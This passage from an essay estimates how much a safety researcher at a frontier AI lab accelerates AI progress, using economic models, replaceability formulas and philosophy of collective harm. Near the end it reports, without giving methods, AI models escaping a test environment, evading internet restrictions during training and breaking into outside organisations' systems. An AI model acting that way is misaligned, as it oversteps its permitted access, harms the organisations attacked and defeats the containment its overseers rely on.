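21 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 3 minutes a year.

To keep the arithmetic simple, earlier examples assumed she causes five days of acceleration. At about six minutes a year (21 × 0.3), before any discount for replacement, she would need more than 1,100 years to cause that much.

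The figure of 10,000 is a round number. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay from early 2026, put each frontier lab's workforce in the single-digit thousands. Together the labs may employ more than 10,000 people, but many of them don't do research. The essay predicted that each lab's effective workforce would grow to tens and then hundreds of thousands as AI systems took on more of the work.

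### Why doubling the researchers doesn't double the progress

A factory that doubles its staff, machines and land can make twice as many chairs, because it can do everything twice. Trammell (2026) explains in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that research is different, because a second copy of a discovery is worth almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into different tasks and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for others. If a training run takes a month and the next experiment depends on its outcome, hiring more researchers won't shorten the wait.

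Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. But if AI greatly increases the supply of research labour, coordination could become the bigger constraint. One more researcher would then add nothing until somebody found a better way to organise the work. He notes that hardly anyone has measured this. One could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time and see when the extra agents start to repeat one another's work.

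Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the relationship as

speed of improvement = θ × Q^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

Q is the quality of a lab's algorithms, K is the computing power it uses for research, and L is its research labour. F combines K and L into a single quantity of research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent φ describes whether ideas get easier or harder to find as algorithms improve. The exponent λ, at most 1, represents the penalty for many people working at the same time.

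The exponent of 0.4 applies to labour alone, so it has to cover both this penalty and the fact that labour is only part of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate labour's part from spending. If a lab divides its budget sensibly, the last dollar it spends on staff does as much for research as the last dollar on computing. Where staff account for a third of the budget, 1 per cent more staff then yields a third of 1 per cent more research effort. The paper cites a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training a model. With no penalty for working in parallel (λ = 1), the exponent on labour would be 0.33 and the 21 minutes would become 17.5. With λ = 0.6, the exponent would be 0.2 and the result 10.5 minutes.

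This reasoning could also understate a researcher's contribution. If a lab would hire more people at current salaries but can't find them, its last hire is worth more to it than her salary. Threshold hiring suggests that some labs are in this position.

The historical record of AI progress isn't enough to determine the exponent. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, using the number of researchers as a proxy for effort. But that comparison measures λ ÷ (1 − φ), which combines two exponents. A ratio of 1 is consistent with both λ = 0.8 and φ = 0.2, and λ = 0.4 and φ = 0.6.

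### Labour against computing power

Researchers also disagree about whether labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. A clever team with few chips might learn as much from small, well-chosen experiments as a less clever team learns from large ones, or its good ideas might go untested until more chips are free.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They used these to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and employees, which is the percentage by which computing power per employee rises when wages rise by one per cent relative to the price of computing. The two inputs are substitutes if the elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case a shortage of either limits the other.

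The basic model gave an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing of 2.58, suggesting that they are strong substitutes. The other model measured computing by the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the size of its largest AI models. Those experiments become more expensive as the AI models grow, even while chips get cheaper. The second estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

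We can't determine from the data which model to believe. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every lab spent a third as much computing on research as on training in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. A constant error in the ratio would matter little, because the method relies on changes over time, but nobody knows whether the ratio stayed the same. The basic result also depends on how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it differently, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1.

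This dispute matters less than it seems for a single hire today, because an extra person's immediate effect depends on labour's share of research effort, whichever model is right. The elasticity determines how that share changes when labour becomes abundant.

Suppose AI agents raise the supply of research labour tenfold, from the equivalent of 10,000 people to 100,000, while computing for experiments stays the same. Labour's share starts at a third, and we ignore the penalty for working in parallel. If the elasticity is 2, labour's share rises to 61 per cent, and one more person adds about 3 minutes a year. If the elasticity is 0.5, the share falls to 5 per cent, and one more person adds about 15 seconds. A researcher who gets ten people's worth of work out of agents that would otherwise stand idle adds ten times as much, which is about 32 minutes with an elasticity of 2 and two and a half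 minutes with an elasticity of 0.5.

The pessimistic case has some support. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, who considered what would happen if each employee were replaced by 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. The main conclusion was that limited computing power for experiments would probably hold progress back. But these five people were judging a 900-fold increase in labour, which is far more than one hire would add. In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Tom Cunningham write that they don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming.

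People may also remain scarce after AI agents make labour abundant. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Those tasks limit how much the others achieve, so a person who can do them contributes more than her share of the combined number of people and agents. The paper leaves out computing power for experiments, which could still limit all the tasks.

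A safety researcher also uses computing power, so hiring her could slow capabilities work overall. Suppose labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing for two thirds, and the lab's supply of chips is fixed. With a spillover share of 0.3, her labour adds 0.3 × ⅓ = 0.1 of what an average researcher and that researcher's chips together contribute to capabilities. If her experiments take 15 per cent of an average researcher's chips away from capabilities work, the loss is 0.15 × ⅔ = 0.1, which cancels the gain from her labour. If they take more, hiring her slows capabilities down.

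OpenAI's superalignment team reportedly never got the computing power it had been promised, which suggests that labs notice when safety research takes chips from other teams. But a lab with enough money can rent more chips instead, and successful safety work may help pay for them.

### Is 21 minutes too high or too low?

The calculation assumes that all progress comes from research. Cunningham and colleagues model capabilities as depending on algorithms multiplied by the computing power used for training. They cite estimates that each year algorithms become about three times as efficient and training computing power grows four- to fivefold. On those figures, algorithms account for about 42 per cent of progress, which reduces the 21 minutes to about nine. They also cite a more recent estimate that algorithms improve tenfold each year, which would give about 13 minutes.

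Growth in the field also shrinks the head start. Cunningham and colleagues report that staff numbers at frontier labs have grown two- to threefold a year. If they double every year for three years, the field will be eight times as large and, with an exponent of 0.4, 2.3 times as fast. Work that takes this year's field 21 minutes will then take about nine. So if powerful AI is three years away, leaving the work undone now would delay powerful AI by about nine minutes.

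AI helps to build better AI, which could make a small head start grow, but a rough estimate suggests that this feedback is too weak to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues use an index of capabilities on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor. They find that each point would have to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent to sustain the acceleration. Using Anthropic engineers' own reports of their gains, which are probably inflated, they calculate about 9 per cent. Whitfill and Cunningham describe this calibration as very loose.

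Even above that threshold, a lead in capability could grow while the lead in time does not, as Karnofsky's reply to his commenter implied. If some things don't speed up, such as the construction of chip factories, powerful AI arrives less than 21 minutes earlier.

The main omission in the other direction is the money a researcher can bring in. Someone who persuades investors to back a lab, or whose method turns a model into a popular product, enables the lab to buy chips and hire staff, in addition to doing her own work. The 21-minute figure is for an average contributor to research, so it is a poor guide to the effect of someone like that.

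Christiano's guess about his own work shows how far from average a person can be. He guessed that it sped up AI by a few days over four years. If the figure was 4.4 days, that is 75 times the 84 minutes that our average researcher adds in that time. But the field was much smaller then. If it had 1,000 people, an average researcher would have added 14 hours in four years, and Christiano would have added seven or eight times as much. That is believable for someone who put himself among the 100 people who had accelerated AI most.

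The table changes one number at a time, starting from the safety researcher's three minutes.

| What varies | Starting value | Range | Acceleration per year of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net hiring effect | 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 to 5 minutes |
| Output exponent | 0.4 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.6 to 6.3 minutes |
| Researchers in the field | 10,000 | 30,000 to 3,000 | 1.1 to 10.5 minutes |
| Spillover share | 0.3 | 0.05 to 0.9 | 0.5 to 9.5 minutes |
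| Her output relative to the average | 1 | 0.5 to 50 | 1.6 to 158 minutes |

Doubling any of these numbers doubles the result, except for the size of the field, where doubling halves it, so the most uncertain numbers matter most. A researcher's own ability changes the result by a factor of 100, and the kind of research she does changes it by a factor of almost 20. The net hiring effect changes it by only a factor of two over the range inferred earlier for experienced safety researchers, or by a factor of ten over the range for all kinds of hire (0.1 to 1). An average researcher who wants to argue that her acceleration is small therefore has a stronger case in the size of the field and the nature of her work than in the other applicants. An exceptional researcher can't rely on either kind of argument without looking closely at what she would actually do.

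### Do the benefits shrink too?

To judge whether three minutes of acceleration matter, we need to compare them with what the researcher does for safety. Suppose 2,000 people work on AI safety and the same output exponent, 0.4, applies to them. One more person then advances the safety field by 526,000 × 0.4 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 105 minutes a year. Before any discount for replacement, her spillover brings more capable AI forward by about six minutes, so the safety field has six fewer minutes to work before it arrives. The gain is about 17 times the loss. If the net hiring effect is 0.5, the loss falls to about three minutes, but the gain also halves and the ratio stays the same.

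On this measure, an average safety researcher's job is clearly worth doing. Someone who still thinks it harmful must believe either that the minutes are worth more than the research done in them, perhaps because governments also need the time, or that most safety research at labs does little to prevent a catastrophe. Or they may have in mind effects this comparison leaves out, such as the reputation a lab gains from its safety team.

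To see what replacement does in such a case, let B be the safety benefit of the researcher's work and A the harm from the acceleration it causes, both in the same unit. B_sub and A_sub are the benefit and harm of the work her substitute would have done. The net hiring effect, *h*, works here as the probability that she adds to the number of people at frontier labs. If she does, the world gains her whole contribution, B − A. If she displaces a substitute, the world gains only the difference between them. The expected effect is therefore

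net = *h*(B − A) + (1 − *h*)[(B − B_sub) − (A − A_sub)].

Collecting terms gives a shorter version:

net = (B − A) − (1 − *h*)(B_sub − A_sub).

Suppose B is 10, A is 12 and *h* is 0.5 for a job. If her substitute is identical, the net effect is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 0 = −1. Replacement halves the harm, but the job is still harmful. An identical substitute can't make a harmful job beneficial, because the formula reduces to *h*(B − A), which has the same sign as B − A unless *h* is zero. If *h* is zero, she is completely replaceable and her taking the job makes no difference.

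If the substitute is an equally good engineer who cares less about safety (B_sub = 6, A_sub = 12), the result is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (4 − 0) = +1. It is now beneficial for her to take the job because she is better at safety than the person she displaces. The table adds two other substitutes and two other values of *h*.

| Substitute | B_sub | A_sub | *h* = 0.2 | *h* = 0.5 | *h* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
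| Identical | 10 | 12 | −0.4 | −1 | −1.6 |
| As good an engineer, worse at safety | 6 | 12 | +2.8 | +1 | −0.8 |
| Weaker at both | 5 | 6 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −1.8 |
| Better at safety | 14 | 12 | −3.6 | −3 | −2.4 |

A harmful job becomes worth taking only if the substitute's net harm exceeds (A − B) ÷ (1 − *h*). In this example, that threshold is 2.5 when *h* is 0.2, 4 when it is 0.5, and 10 when it is 0.8. So a researcher who justifies a harmful job by arguing that her substitute would be worse also needs to be quite replaceable. If labs are hiring everyone who meets their standard, she rarely displaces the substitute, so the harm he would do is hardly relevant.

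The formula also gives MacAskill's result for Sophie at the petrochemical company. In his example, B_sub is zero, A_sub equals A and *h* is zero, so the net effect is B. The more her arrival adds to the number of engineers, the more of the harm we subtract, until the discount disappears at *h* = 1.

The next candidate, if not hired, may take another job at a frontier lab and displace someone else, so B_sub and A_sub should cover everything the labs lose at the end of this chain of displacements. People who use the "better me than someone worse" defence usually picture the next candidate as an engineer who doesn't care about catastrophe. Even if they are right, the defence fails if the person the labs finally lose is weaker at both safety and engineering, because the third row of the table then applies.

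### Are safety discoveries harder to replace?

Defenders could also argue that rivals would soon have made the safety researcher's capabilities discoveries but not her safety discoveries. If so, her substitute, or the rest of the field, would match A much more closely than B.

Safety work is probably harder to replace than work that improves capabilities. Companies pay many people to look for improvements because better products earn them money. A theoretical result about keeping AI under control may help every developer, so no company has much reason to pay for it alone. The safety field is also smaller, and fewer people are likely to be close to the same answer on any given question.

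But the same discovery often both improves safety and speeds up capabilities. Whoever developed RLHF next would have supplied its safety benefit along with its commercial one, so in such cases replaceability discounts both the benefit and the harm of hiring her. Theoretical work that nobody else would do usually does little to speed up capabilities, so there is little acceleration to discount.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) responds to the common observation that AI agents contribute to frontier research but pick only the low-hanging fruit. It compares an agent that helps to optimise an algorithm to a robot that helps to pick apples. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a model run more efficiently, and less where they are hard to check, as in designing a new architecture. Both capabilities and safety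 include work of each kind, so AI agents may make a researcher who works on safety problems that can be reliably scored as replaceable as any engineer.

A safety discovery does not necessarily keep more of its value than a capabilities discovery just because other teams would have taken longer to make it. Suppose another team would make her safety discovery twelve months later. A protective technique prevents a catastrophe only if it is ready in time, so if there is a 10 per cent chance that the first dangerous system arrives during those twelve months, the chance that her earlier discovery prevents a catastrophe is at most 10 per cent. Other researchers could also build on her result during the year, which adds to its value. A capabilities discovery made two months early, however, may bring AI forward by a few days whenever AI arrives.

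### What each of them would do elsewhere

So far the formula has treated the displaced substitute as if he stopped working, and the researcher as if she would do nothing if she declined. Let D be the value of what the substitute does after leaving frontier labs, and E the value of what the researcher would do if she turned the job down, including any effect on whoever she would displace there. Then

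net = (B − A) − (1 − *h*)(B_sub − A_sub) + (1 − *h*)D − E.

In the earlier example of the substitute who was worse at safety, *h* was 0.5 and the net effect was +1. If he goes on to do useful testing at a government institute, with D = 4, the total rises to +3. If he joins a start-up that develops faster training methods and sells them to the labs, with D = −4, the total falls to −1. Neither the researcher nor the lab is likely to know which job the substitute would choose.

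She knows much more about her own alternatives. Suppose she has an offer from a university where her research would be worth 3. Even if her substitute then does nothing important, joining the lab now scores 1 − 3 = −2, although the job looked beneficial when she compared herself only with him. Her own alternative always counts in full, while what the substitute does, at the lab or elsewhere, counts only to the extent that she displaces him, which gives it a weight of one fifth at *h* = 0.8.

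## What happens when many researchers use the argument

Our calculations have so far treated everyone else's choices as fixed. Suppose two researchers apply for the last post on a lab's safety team. Each can truthfully say that if she refused it, the other would take it. But if both refuse, the post stays empty. Each is replaceable only because the other is willing to take the post, so a discount that is correct for each researcher individually can be wrong when applied to both together.

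On the figures in the last section, an average safety researcher's work brings AI forward by six minutes a year, three of which would not happen without her. If 1,000 such researchers each count only those three minutes, their total is 50 hours, although together they bring AI forward by 100. If all 1,000 left and nobody replaced them, the labs would lose the equivalent of 300 average researchers out of 10,000. Progress would slow by about 1.2 per cent, or a little over four days a year. So a boycott by safety researchers alone would not slow AI much, though it would do far more if capabilities researchers joined in.

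### Glover's bandits and Parfit's groups

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's paper "It makes no difference whether or not I do it" (1975) takes its title from a common excuse. People who use it often mean only that their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered them with a story, retold in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), in which a hundred bandits raid a village of a hundred people and each eats one villager's lunch. When the bandits return a week later, they have some scruples about doing it again. Each lunch consists of 100 beans, and nobody can taste the difference one bean makes, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. The villagers go hungry as before, but no bandit has noticeably harmed any of them.

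Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a fraction of the total harm, which he called the principle of divisibility. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) explains that each bandit's share still equals one villager's lunch, no matter how many plates the beans came from.

Even three minutes of acceleration can matter. Suppose a method for controlling advanced AI will be ready at some point in a ten-year period, with every minute equally likely, and that everyone dies if AI arrives first. If AI would otherwise arrive during that period, bringing it forward by three minutes raises the chance of extinction by about one in 1.75 million, which is roughly 4,600 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. Under the same assumptions, the researcher's safety work prevents about 17 times as many expected deaths, so that benefit may still justify taking the job.

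The story of the bandits doesn't involve replacement, because if one bandit stays at home, each villager keeps one more bean. He would be replaceable only if another bandit were waiting to eat whatever he left. Glover accepted that an act isn't wrong if it really makes no difference, though he thought people often overlook an act's side effects.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit was less willing to excuse such acts. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it does no harm by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he included only the smallest group who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently.

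Parfit's principle works better for the two gunmen than for job applicants. If the lab would have replaced the whole safety team from a long queue of applicants, the team could not have prevented the acceleration by refusing the jobs. The smallest group that could have prevented it then includes people in the queue, who have so far done nothing. The principle applies more easily to a lab that has no queue but can manage without a few of its staff.

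### One refusal among a thousand

Suppose a project stalls if at least 200 of its 1,000 researchers refuse to work on it, and a stall delays more capable AI by 100 days. If all 1,000 take part, no researcher could have stalled the project alone, but any 200 could have done so together. Each researcher therefore belongs to a group that Parfit would hold responsible.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, argues that people in this position can still have a reason to refuse, based on the expected consequences. In his example, a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25, so any customer might trigger an order. Similarly, any researcher who joins a lab might trigger a change in the labs' hiring plans.

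A researcher's refusal stops the project only if exactly 199 of the other 999 refuse. The probability she assigns to this depends on what she believes about the other researchers.

| What she believes about the other 999 | Chance that exactly 199 refuse | Expected delay from her refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently has a 10% chance of refusing | Less than one in a billion billion | Effectively none |
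| Any number from 0 to 999 is equally likely to refuse | 0.1% | 2.4 hours |
| Each independently has a 20% chance of refusing | 3.2% | 3.2 days |

The first row illustrates an objection from *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) that one person's expected effect can be far below the average effect, because many systems have enough slack to absorb small changes. A butcher who throws away unsold chickens every night may not notice one missing customer, and a project that expects about 100 refusals can easily cope with one more.

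*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) replies that the best arguments against bothering to act alone usually apply to acting together too. This is true in our example if only 100 of the researchers are worried, since the project would survive even if they all refused. But if 250 are worried, they could stop it by refusing together. Each might still see no point in refusing because she expects the others to carry on, and if all 250 rely on the replaceability argument, the others will carry on.

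They also shouldn't divide the 100 days among those who refuse. Kagan cites an example of Parfit's in which five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. If we credited each of them with five lives, the fifth could use this to justify helping the group when she could have saved somebody else. A safety researcher who claims an equal share of her team's achievements makes the same mistake.

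Kagan's argument works only if at least one act makes a difference. He considers a victim wired to a machine with 1,000 switches, each of which raises the current too little for the victim to feel. Kagan argues that some switch must nevertheless change how the victim feels, or else all 1,000 together could not take him from comfort to agony. Julia Nefsky replied in 2011 that this doesn't follow, because pain may have vague boundaries, as baldness does. Losing enough hairs makes a man bald, but no single hair's loss need make him bald. If no single switch makes the pain worse, there is no trigger whose probability we could estimate.

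*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) answers that either many contributions make very small differences or a few make large ones. That seems right for the arrival date of AI, since a minute's difference is real even if nobody notices it, and a safeguard might be ready a minute too late. Nefsky's objection is stronger when applied to a lab's reputation. A hundred respected safety researchers may make a lab look responsible even though no single researcher's arrival changed how it looked.

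Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, discusses Parfit's case of ten thousand people who can each add a pint of water to a cart for ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man only a drop. Nefsky doesn't conclude that each person can do as they like, but she argues that telling someone to do her part is no answer if she thinks her pint is useless. We have to show how it could help even if it doesn't decide the outcome. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, proposes that an act can help by making an outcome more secure, meaning roughly that more would have to change to prevent it. If a researcher accepts a job on our project, it takes 200 refusals by others to stop it, compared with 199 if she refuses.

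### Influence and evidence

A researcher may also be wrong to treat the other 999 choices as independent of her own. If 190 others are already going to refuse and her public refusal persuades nine more, she has stopped the project, although her absence alone would not have stopped it. Glover used the term "spirals" for cases in which one act makes similar acts more likely, as when voters abandon a party because it has been losing support.

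A conditional pledge is an even more direct kind of influence. Each researcher promises to refuse only if at least 199 others make the same promise. Nobody gives up a job unless 200 people sign, and each signature makes the next more worthwhile. Staff would need to trust one another, and the lab could respond by training replacements. If the lab could replace half of those who left, the project would be 200 people short only after 400 refusals.

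Her choice may also be evidence about what others will do, even if they never hear about her choice. Suppose 250 of the researchers took the same career advice and read the same papers. If she finds the replaceability argument convincing, most of them probably do too. Hofstadter (1985) imagines an institute that offers a billion dollars to twenty people who can't contact one another, and pays only if exactly one of them replies, in which case that person gets the money. If everyone reasons that they can only win by replying, all twenty reply and nobody gets anything. Hofstadter's solution is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if it shows a particular number, which gives a 38 per cent chance of exactly one reply.

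Worried researchers would presumably not want every lab to lose its whole safety team, so those who reason alike may do best by following a rule that leads them to act differently. Under such a rule, people with good alternatives might refuse to work at labs, while those with unusual influence inside a lab stay. Philosophers disagree about whether a researcher has any reason to act on a correlation between her choice and other people's if she can't affect that correlation, the issue Carlsmith raised about rival developers.

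Many refusals neither influence other researchers nor provide evidence about what they will do. For example, someone who quietly declines an offer because her husband has a job in another city persuades nobody, and she can't infer from her decision what other worried researchers will do. She is right to treat their choices as fixed in her calculation.

### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up, so he left. He is usually described as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. The Americans tested the bomb about seven months later, and there is no sign that his departure delayed it.

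His refusal could hardly influence his colleagues, because he agreed not to tell them why he had refused. Security officers had suspected him of spying, and he said only that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His refusal also wasn't good evidence of what the others would do. He later recalled that some stayed out of scientific curiosity, some because they thought the bomb would save American lives, and some because they feared for their careers.

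Rotblat had much more influence afterwards. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and in 1995 he and the organisation shared the Nobel Peace Prize. Leaving early probably gave him moral authority, but it wasn't necessary for this work, since Leo Szilard, who had stayed with the project, also attended the first conference.

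### The letter, the resignations and the pauses of 2026

In July 2026, staff at frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. An early count was 1,134 signatories (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and the total later passed 1,200. The signatories included Dario Amodei, several of his Anthropic co-founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

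The signatories described the threshold problem among companies, each under pressure not to slow down alone. But they didn't threaten to stop work or even ask for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi praised the wording because people could sign without believing it was time to slow down. One signatory at Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of how many people would refuse to work on a dangerous project.

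The letter may still have changed what staff believe about one another. John Schulman, now at another AI company, Thinking Machines, signed it because it helped to create "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. A worried employee who had assumed she was almost alone could see that more than a thousand others shared some of her concerns, and those others could see this too. That might move her from the first row of our table to the second.

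Resigning requires a greater sacrifice than signing a letter, so it is better evidence of what someone would give up. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that several safety researchers publicly left leading labs within a week in February. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had more visible effects. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed that the companies might be racing towards catastrophe. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in early October and called for labs to be run like nuclear plants.

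It is harder to tell whether these departures changed what the companies did. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that public attention surged after Coxon's announcement and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. But Sam Altman had already suggested in July that the industry might have to slow down. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) connects his remarks to OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. Executives had formed this view without Coxon's resignation, though the resignation may have made it easier for them to repeat it.

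OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some training and testing after security incidents, and I know of no evidence that staff at either company forced these decisions by refusing to work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, according to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI announced a broader pause after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. A month later it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

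The pauses do show that competition doesn't completely fix the pace of AI development. If a pause delays more capable AI by one day, a researcher who raises the chance of that pause by one percentage point causes an expected delay of about 14 minutes. That is as much as an average safety researcher speeds up AI in nearly five years. Someone who investigates incidents or argues for stopping could plausibly have that much effect. The delay would be smaller if rivals kept going or the paused lab caught up afterwards.

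In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin argues that staff can influence their employers because companies are afraid of losing them and putting off recruits. He describes how Anthropic promised to rewrite part of a draft AI bill after heavy criticism, though much of that criticism came from outside the company. The clearest case of staff using this power is from November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. They would have been hard to replace all at once, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. Altman was back within a week. But the staff used their power to bring back a chief executive, not to slow down AI, so the case shows that staff can change a lab's course but not that they will make it more careful.

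### If the cautious leave first

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 300 of whom are cautious. If 200 of the cautious ones resign and the lab replaces 150 of them with people who aren't worried, its workforce shrinks by 5 per cent and, with the output exponent of 0.4 used earlier, its research slows by about 2 per cent. But the share of cautious researchers falls from 30 per cent to about 11 per cent, and there may be too few of them left to stop a dangerous release.

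The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation declines, the people who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, which removes the critics most likely to improve it. The work can also pass from one company to another. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract, but the Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

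This is a serious objection to uncoordinated resignations, but it depends on cautious researchers having influence while they stay. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging example. In July 1945, Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on publicly stated terms, but the petition did not reach him before the bombing of Hiroshima. The objection also provides no criterion for when to leave, since the worse a lab becomes, the more it seems to need its remaining cautious staff. Researchers who agree in advance on what would make them resign together avoid some of this difficulty, because the lab can keep them by changing course.

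Cautious researchers may not be able to stay at a lab even if they want to. Later in 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had raised concerns about new model designs that might be harder to understand or control. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this. Whoever is right, a researcher who justifies joining a lab by the influence she will have in a future crisis should consider that she may no longer work there when it comes.
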